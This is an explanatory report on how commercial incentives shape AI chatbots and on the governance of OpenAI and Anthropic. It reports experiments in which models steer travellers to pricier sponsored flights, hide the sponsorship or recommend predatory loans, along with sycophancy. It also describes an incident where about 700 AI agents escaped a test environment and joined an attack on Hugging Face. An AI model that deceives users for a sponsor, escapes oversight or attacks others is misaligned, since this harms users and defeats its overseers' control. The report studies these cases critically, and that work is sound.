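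Simulated accounts that appeared to belong to poorer people were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of household income, so they were about a third lower for an income $20,000 higher. The audit can't show why. Advertisers might have chosen poorer users, or the conversations on those accounts might have covered different topics.

Ads could do more harm if companies put them into chatbots' answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* by asking 23 models to act as booking assistants. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the models favour airlines that paid the company a commission. Given a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

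xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight in 83% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 50%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. But in the disclosure test, Claude failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5.1. In another test, a sponsor offered a service likely to harm the user, such as a predatory loan, and GPT-5.1 recommended it 71% of the time.

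These models were following a suggestion from a pretend employer, so the experiment resembles what a travel company could do with a model it rents. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT's real ads affect its advice. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated part of the experiment and found that asking for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. Users who know this can protect themselves, but somebody who trusts the assistant has no reason to ask for a table.

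A company that relied on its sales figures might not notice the problem either. *TourMart* (2026) points out that travel platforms usually compare two versions of a product by counting bookings. A message that helps a traveller find a better hotel and one that steers them to a worse hotel with a higher commission can both raise that count. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when its user trial measured whether people liked the answers but not whether the answers were good for them.

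### Companions and young users

Some products' main attraction is companionship. On Character.AI, people talk to invented characters who may act as friends, mentors or romantic partners. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 of its users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had stayed closely involved with chatbots tended to have lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person.

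The links were weak. People who were one standard deviation more involved at the start had well-being only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through this route. The study also can't show which came first, since people may turn to a chatbot because they see little of their friends. The three-week trial found no drop in time spent with others when it compared flattering and neutral AIs, but it didn't test whether having an AI companion at all keeps people at home.

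Zhang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbots intensively at the start were much more likely to be using them a year later (each standard deviation of early use nearly doubled the odds). If sustained use does lower well-being, the users a companion chatbot harms most will also be among its company's most loyal.

Teenagers are an important part of this market. According to a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, about three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, and more than half use one at least a few times a month. Researchers have less experimental evidence about teenagers than about adults. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, for example, were 38 years old on average. Parents can cancel a subscription if the product isn't free, but they may never see their children's conversations.

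### The families' lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They claim in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that the company failed to warn users and that it was responsible for their son's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of having technology to block requests for copyrighted material but choosing not to use it for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI published plans for better safeguards on the day of the filing.

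OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both sides could be partly right, because a chatbot might recommend a helpline many times and still say something harmful in between.

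Other families have also sued. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Courthouse News reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a case about a murder-suicide despite a similar case in state court. The ruling was procedural and didn't decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

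The families' central claim, that ChatGPT's design caused these deaths, remains an allegation. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI did admit that sycophancy can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the process for approving releases.

### Buyers who check

Businesses have more reason than most individuals to avoid models that give bad answers, because they pay for the mistakes. Wu and colleagues mention that Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. A company with that risk wants a model that gets facts right, whether or not customers enjoy talking to it. The company can also test several models on its own records before it signs a contract. This fits the behaviour of the banks and health-care firms that preferred Claude because they thought it was more secure.

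Paying customers also get some protection from ads. OpenAI keeps ads off every plan above Go, including its business plans. Anthropic has promised that Claude will carry no ads and that advertisers won't influence its answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). The promise is good for users, but it costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. Google can already sell ads beside its AI search summaries. In January it said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026), but all three companies could change their policies.

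Customers seem to discipline AI companies over faults they notice and dislike, such as a wrong refund policy or embarrassingly heavy flattery. They do much less to discourage ordinary flattery, because many of them prefer it and rate the product more highly for it. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve this problem, and the experiments so far support them. Business buyers are stricter, but they mostly check whether a model works for the business. For example, a travel agency could test models carefully, choose the most reliable one and use it to sell customers overpriced flights.

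## Did nonprofit control hold at OpenAI?

When customers don't object to a harmful product, stopping it requires someone willing to give up sales. OpenAI's founders gave that job to a nonprofit, which controls the business and is supposed to put its mission ahead of money. At the end of 2026, the nonprofit still chooses the company's directors, but it lost its one public fight with staff and investors and has since given up many of its powers.

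### A company inside a nonprofit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no stockholders. Its directors chose their own successors, so donors could not vote them out. Elon Musk, who gave $38 million in the early years, competed with Sam Altman to run the organisation and left the board in 2018. The only outsiders with authority over the directors were the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general represents the intended beneficiaries of the state's charities, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, where OpenAI has its offices.

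The nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits everyone. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign by former OpenAI employees and advocacy groups, points out that building AGI is not itself the purpose. A board that thought AGI was too dangerous to sell could refuse to sell it and still serve the mission.

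In 2019, when donations could no longer pay for the largest models, OpenAI set up a for-profit company that capped investors' returns. Any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board managed the company under an operating agreement that put the mission first, and investors had no vote on who ran it. The nonprofit would also decide what to do with AGI, which OpenAI excluded from the technology it licensed to Microsoft, a major investor. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern."

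On paper, the board could therefore dismiss the chief executive, hold back a model or keep AGI off the market, and no investor could overrule it.

### The board dismisses Altman

Six months after that testimony, on 17 November 2023, the board used its greatest power. Four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They didn't need Microsoft's permission, but they couldn't run the company without its staff, and the threat of a mass departure to Microsoft brought Altman back within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, lost their seats. Of the four, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

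People still disagree about how much the dismissal was about safety. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the mission required it. WilmerHale, a law firm OpenAI hired to review the dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts could be partly right, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them.

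### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have hired its own staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have owned shares but had no more control than any other minority stockholder. If the company had neglected its mission, only its stockholders could have sued.

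Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. The open letter called on both officials to intervene. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the idea and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, while OpenAI describes constructive dialogue with them.

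OpenAI may have had another reason to keep nonprofit control. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was already considering special voting rights for the nonprofit in February 2025, as a defence against a takeover by Musk. Nonprofit control, which can protect the public from a company's managers, can also help those managers block an unwelcome buyer.

Critics of the May plan pointed out that the old operating agreement had put the mission above everything else, while the directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance it against stockholders' interests. Not For Private Gain argued that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter gave them one. In a letter to Bonta's office ten days after the change of plan, OpenAI (2025) said it was meeting all its legal obligations and would continue to.

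OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general had obtained 20 commitments in exchange for not objecting. The result fell between the old structure and the plan that OpenAI had dropped:

| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the nonprofit control the company? | Yes, it manages it | No | It appoints the directors and can block unsafe releases |
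| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in decisions about safety and security |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety powers |
| What is the nonprofit's financial claim? | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |
| Can the attorneys general oversee the business? | Yes, through the nonprofit | Hardly at all | Yes, through the nonprofit's powers and the 20 commitments |

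### Safety decisions

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) partly closes the gap critics had noticed. It requires the charter to bar directors from considering stockholders' interests in safety and security decisions, so the directors in the three-week example could not weigh lost sales against the extra tests.

The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors of the nonprofit (now called the OpenAI Foundation), can stop a model's release. The company must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even if the model has passed the company's own tests and the chief executive and all the company's directors want to release it immediately.

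The memorandum doesn't define "safety and security." It refers to an unpublished document from September 2024 that sets out the committee's authority. The term surely covers an ability to build biological weapons, but it's less clear whether the committee could block a chatbot that flatters people or an advertising system that exploits them. OpenAI separately promises to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others, but doesn't say by how much.

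On issues other than safety and security, directors can balance the mission against profit. *Not For Private Gain* objects that these issues include lobbying, where a company's commercial interests may also conflict with the public's.

The company also adopts OpenAI's 2018 charter as its guide to carrying out the mission. The charter contains an unusual promise to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. According to Not For Private Gain, the promise doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

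### Who sits on both boards

The Foundation's directors are supposed to supervise the company's directors, but they are mostly the same people. At the time of the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including Altman, who runs the company.

The exception was the committee's chairman, Zico Kolter. The agreement bars the chair from the company's board but lets the chair attend all its meetings and see everything its directors see. Within a year, the Foundation had to have a second director who served only there. Everyone else could keep both seats. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance," and separate boards might know less and quarrel more. But a director who has voted for a release at the company would find it hard to criticise that release at the Foundation.

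One clause meant to help requires most of the company's directors to be independent, meaning that they don't work for it and have no interest that could compromise their judgement. But the company's own board decides who qualifies. Another clause requires directors with two seats to attend yearly training on their duties, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

The company must also provide the Foundation with staff, models and other support without charge. If the two disagree about how much the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. This gives the board a strong power if its directors want to use it.

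### Notice and oversight

California gets regular information and some warning of major changes. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires. Some of the Foundation's directors must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter.

The Foundation has to give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to any of these steps:

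- a change in who controls the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a loss of the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or another serious reduction in its special rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Bonta's office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine such a step. The notice gives the state time to go to court but not a veto. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent, and it accepted that the San Francisco courts would hear disputes about the agreement.

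Delaware's terms are nearly the same but leave out the promises about California. Jennings spent about a year on her review and hired an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the deal.

### Control without owning most of the company

The Foundation owns two kinds of share, but its power comes from its Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or weaken the rights of those shares.

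At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation's ordinary shares made up about 26% of the company and were worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire ordinary stake and still control the board.

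Other stockholders have one way to push back, which is to remove directors with two-thirds of the votes. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against them, they would need about 90% of the remaining votes, and Microsoft alone could stop them by not voting. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 10%, they would need only about 74% of the rest. In either case, the Foundation would appoint the replacements.

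A delayed release could cost the Foundation a lot of money. It held $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, as reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140 billion of this was shares and the rest was rights to more shares. If a delay lowered the share price by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on its shares alone, more than the $1 billion it set as its minimum spending for the year from March 2026.

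The Foundation also holds a right that pays off only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the company issued no new shares, it would then be worth over $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could lead the Foundation to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

So far the Foundation has given away little of its wealth. In 2025 it made about $41 million in grants, or $1 for every $4,000 of its assets at the end of the year. It started the year with only $14 million, so the slow start isn't surprising. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the Foundation. But Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still counts as a public charity, which exempts it from that rule.

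### What the court decided in Musk's case

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had betrayed a commitment to keep it a nonprofit and had unjustly enriched themselves. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board, and award $150 billion in damages for charity (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was attacking a competitor of his own company, xAI.

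After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and OpenAI argued that any harm had happened before 2021. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as well as a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

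According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. The court therefore didn't decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, or whether they had made money they weren't entitled to. OpenAI can't fairly treat the verdict as approval of its restructuring. Musk was right that the court never ruled on the merits, but he also said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which no jury has found.

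Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would struggle, because the jury had decided a question of fact and had plenty of evidence for its answer. Even a successful appeal would be about timing, so it wouldn't by itself establish that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

The trial produced some of the best public evidence on how nonprofit control works. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. He said nobody had resisted. The public doesn't know which models were delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI lost as a result.

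### The first year under the agreement

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's record against all 20 commitments. It judged that OpenAI was keeping 5 and presumed it was keeping 8 more, for which there was little public evidence either way. It rated 3 as possibly broken: considering only the mission in safety decisions, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The remaining 4 were partly kept, uncertain or not yet due. The group opposed the restructuring, but it gave OpenAI credit for Kolter's delays and some well-qualified hires.

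Its main worry was an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out that summer. About 700 AI agents escaped from a test environment and took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity with the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and by 7 July OpenAI had patched it and resumed testing.

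Either the committee knew about the warning signs and let the tests continue, which was poor judgement, or nobody told it, and its right to approve safety decisions was of little use. OpenAI hasn't said which is true, though it has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has any staff of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court in May that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation, although the nonprofit has the power to stop a release.

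On 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as its second director without a seat on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, then founded a nonprofit that does similar research. He has also tested AI models for the American government. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his warning that the AI industry, including OpenAI, isn't on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He kept his government job but will stay out of any work there on OpenAI or on testing models.

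Christiano can tell whether a technical explanation makes sense, which partly answers the worry that guardians know too little. He has also publicly criticised the company he now helps oversee. But in July the Foundation had added two other directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who sit on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers. The share of Foundation directors who sit on both boards therefore fell only from seven in eight to nine in eleven.

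*OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website that marked the agreement's first anniversary, says that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also lists business ties between OpenAI and its leaders. For example, about two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner company. These ties are a reason to doubt OpenAI's own judgement of which directors are independent, though they don't prove that anyone made a bad decision.

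The site's charge that OpenAI removed safety from its mission needs qualifying. It is based on a change in how the nonprofit describes itself, but the nonprofit's legal purpose is the same as before, and Not For Private Gain counts the promise to keep that purpose as fulfilled. The report card's claim that OpenAI has closed several safety teams is stronger, though companies sometimes move such work elsewhere.

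OpenAI gives a much more favourable account, calling its arrangement the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The OpenAI Foundation said Christiano's appointment would bring in someone prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. In November the company also began letting four outside groups study its models and safeguards on its premises, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. This could help the committee a good deal if the assessors' findings reach it without going through managers first.

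Bonta's office is still involved. Bracy reported in July that the office had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI. According to the report card, the office announced in September that it was looking into the Hugging Face attack.

### Weak guardians, poor judgement or a useful regulator

The events of 2023 support the view that mission guardians are too weak. In 2025 the nonprofit also gave up the cap on returns, its direct management of the company and its right to keep AGI off the market, all of which could have cost investors a great deal. Kolter's delays are evidence against this view, since a powerless committee wouldn't have obtained them. But managers who accept a short delay to a minor model might still fight a long delay to an important one.

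Fried and Reiter consider the episode bad for both investors and the mission. The directors handled the dismissal badly. They gave employees no detailed reasons for it, so even those who shared the directors' concerns had little cause to support them.

Lasting damage to investors is harder to find. They valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and $852 billion by May 2026, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A better explanation also might not have saved the directors, because a board that puts large fortunes at risk will meet resistance. Brockman, who resigned in protest and returned with Altman, told the court that his stake is now worth about $30 billion.

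Neither account explains why the nonprofit came out of 2025 with more power than OpenAI had planned to leave it. The attorneys general are the most likely reason. Fear of a takeover by Musk could explain why OpenAI wanted the nonprofit to control the board, but not why it agreed to let a committee halt its releases or to give California 21 days' notice of major changes. Investors also had no obvious reason to ask for those terms.

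But the attorneys general preserved the power to say no without ensuring that anyone would use it. They can sue if the Foundation's directors ignore the mission, but they first have to find out what the directors knew and decided, and their regular meetings with OpenAI are private. They had this influence only because OpenAI began as a charity, unlike companies such as xAI.

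## Does Anthropic's trust constrain the company?

Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so no attorney general supervises the people who guard its mission or could bargain on their behalf, as the attorneys general of Delaware and California did at OpenAI. The founders themselves designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to constrain the company. The trust looks strong against outside investors, but it is much weaker against the founders, at least when Anthropic's employees agree with them.

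### From one director to four

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that becoming a public benefit corporation allowed the company's directors to put the public ahead of stockholders, but didn't make them accountable to anyone who wanted them to do so. The founders therefore created the trust and gave its trustees, who would gain nothing from higher profits, some of the power to choose directors.

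The trust's power was meant to grow gradually. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a plan for the trust to elect one of the five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised enough money. Anthropic must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and letting a majority of the shares change hands. The warning gives the trustees time to act through the directors they have chosen, but it doesn't let them veto the step.

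The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust can fill four of them. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, notes that the directors chosen by the trust became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

That majority lasted only a few weeks. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, which left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the rules in force before the public offering, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so his side would have won any vote that split along those lines. The seat was still empty in late October. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling it, and loops thinks they should have done so quickly but doesn't know why they didn't.

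### The trustees

The trust has five seats, and the trustees choose who fills them. Trustees serve one-year terms. According to Anthropic (2026), they hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors.

The trust had four trustees in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, had become a trustee in January but was no longer listed.

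The current trustees are accomplished people with their own reputations, and they don't need Anthropic's approval, but none has made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation in September, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Weiss's worry that outside directors know too little also applies to the trustees.

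Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing for the public offering gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can therefore stop decisions only indirectly, by giving advice and by choosing directors who are willing to say no.

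### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote a share on general matters, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
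| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

The general matters include stockholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. If at least four of the seven founders agree, they win every such vote, even if every other stockholder opposes them. Anthropic can sell any number of new shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%.

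If most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote is split the same way as the Class A votes, so public stockholders could decide the result. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A holders otherwise "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. The trust's power has no such end date. When the founders' special share disappears, other stockholders will elect the three remaining directors, but only about a third of the board will be up for election each year. KSL's Reuters article *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that companies once used staggered elections like these to resist hostile takeovers.

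Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their stake, but this won't weaken the founders' control, because the special share gives them the same control however few ordinary shares they keep. Dario Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities under agreements the charities can't cancel (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

### If the trust's directors wanted to wait

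Suppose all seven directors are in place and Anthropic has finished a new model. The trust's four directors want to hold it back for six months because they don't believe the safety tests. The other three want to release it, as do the founders and nearly all the public stockholders.

If the board voted four to three to delay a model's release, the founders could hold a stockholder vote and win it overwhelmingly. But directors run a Delaware company, so a resolution calling for the release would normally be only advice. Stockholders couldn't dismiss the four directors who voted to wait either, because that power belongs to the trust. A stockholder could sue, but Delaware law gives directors so much freedom in such decisions that the suit would probably fail.

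The founders' easiest route would be to win over one of the people in the trust's four seats. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which relays a TechCrunch report, one "designated" seat differs from the other three because the trust needs the approval of the board's nominating committee to fill it, or to remove its holder without alleging misconduct. If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees decide. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on the committee. Stock-exchange rules would normally require independent directors on it, but they exempt Anthropic because the trust controls the board.

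Suppose the designated director changes sides, and the board now votes four to three for release. The trust tries to replace that director with someone more cautious. The committee objects, the employees vote to keep the director, and Anthropic releases the model. So the trust fully controls only three of the seven seats, and its majority depends on a fourth seat that the employees may decide.

This arrangement also limits the founders. They can't remove a designated director who stays loyal to the trust, and the committee might not take their side. A sitting director could therefore probably sustain a six-month delay. The trust would find it harder to maintain an unpopular policy for years, because the designated seat would eventually have to be filled again.

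Employees might well support the trust, since many joined because of the company's caution. But they also own shares whose value could fall if the model came out late. They presumably vote with their Class E stock, which they lose if they join a competitor. That rule keeps competitors' staff from voting, but it also excludes people who left in protest and took jobs at another AI company.

Now suppose the founders want to delay a release and the public stockholders don't. The founders and the trust together choose the whole board, so the public stockholders can't force the release. They can sell their shares, which may lower the price. Anthropic is far better protected from the stock market than the trust is from Anthropic's insiders.

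### Can anyone abolish the trust?

In 2024 AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that nobody outside the company knew how many of them it would take. A low threshold would make the trust almost useless, because investors could remove it the first time it cost them a lot of money, while a very high one would let a few stockholders who supported the trust block the rest. Anthropic had told the public about the trust for years without publishing the agreement that would show what the threshold was.

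The criticism was fair. Fried and Reiter's "kill switch" is the same power described from the investors' side. loops found no provision for overriding the trust in the company's charter as it stood in early October. The trust's share could not be converted into ordinary stock without the trust's consent, so any kill switch had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

Anthropic filed that agreement on 26 October as one of 33 exhibits, along with a separate agreement among the founders. This met the critics' main demand, though three years late. The filing also showed that the trust has a continuing right to a majority of the board and that the founders have a majority of the general vote. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

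A kill switch would most endanger the trust in the first hypothetical case, where the founders and public stockholders both want the model released. Together they make up nearly all of the voters, and no supermajority rule protects a minority that small. The trust is safer if the founders support it, because the other stockholders could meet few supermajority thresholds without them.

Some documents are still secret. loops mentions an earlier voting agreement that might have bound the trust to choose particular directors. Rijo's description of the exhibits doesn't mention it, though such agreements usually end when a company goes public. Anthropic also blacked out the revenue targets that affect some of its funding. The public knows little about how the trustees use their power. Kolter testified that his committee at OpenAI had formally asked for two delays, but nobody has given a comparable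 account of Anthropic's trust.

### The refusal to the Pentagon

The costliest public test of Anthropic's principles so far came from the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

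In early 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of its AI, and gave it until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he might cancel the contract, declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or use a Cold War production law to compel it. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic had forbidden. They objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

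Dario Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democracy and that today's AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He didn't rule out such weapons permanently, and he offered to keep supplying Claude for other military work.

President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them six months to switch. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant mainly for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. The designation put much more than the $200 million at risk, because military contractors might also have to stop using Claude. Anthropic told a court that the penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by as much as several billion dollars.

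Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two procurement laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the label under one of the laws. She found that the government had probably been punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label under the other law while it considered the case. Neither ruling decided whether the penalties were lawful. Amodei still attended a White House briefing with Trump and other AI executives on 29 September.

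People can disagree about whether the refusal served the public. Those who fear government surveillance will be glad that a company could refuse. But Amodei, unlike the government, was not elected, and a company with different values could use the same freedom to refuse something most of the public wants.

### The founders or the structure?

The trust probably wasn't the deciding factor when Amodei turned the Pentagon down. Its directors held at most three of the six filled board seats at the time, so they couldn't have forced him to refuse, and they didn't become a majority until seven weeks later. He also didn't need special legal protection, because the directors of an ordinary company could have made the same decision and explained that a reputation for spying would drive customers away.

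OpenAI also has mission guardians, yet it reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. Altman said the deal included the same two limits, though critics doubted that its wording was as strict. Either way, guardians don't reliably lead a company to refuse. The founders' strong views on these two uses are the simplest explanation for Anthropic's refusal.

The structure may still have helped Anthropic's leaders give up money for a principle. Investors had chosen only one of the company's directors, so they could complain about the lost business but couldn't easily replace Amodei. The founders' 50.1% now strengthens this protection.

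The Pentagon dispute tested whether the trust protects the founders, not whether it constrains them. In the same week, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The public can apparently rely on the founders when the founders feel strongly about an issue, but the trust is meant to cover the cases where they don't. To show that the trust constrains the founders, its directors would have to block something profitable that the founders wanted to do.

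Self-interest also explains part of the refusal. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store two days later, and Anthropic might have lost researchers who had joined for its principles if it had given in. Still, Amodei couldn't have known customers would respond so well, and the government had already announced what it might do, so the refusal is good evidence that he was willing to risk a lot of money.

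### What investors bought

Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. The Associated Press called it the largest offering on record, at about $81 billion. By 4 December the shares were worth about 45% more, according to Forlini.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because the company has to balance their interests against its mission. Investors also have almost no say in who runs Anthropic. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can refuse when commercial interests and the mission conflict, and buyers of the stock had as much reason to ask this as anyone.

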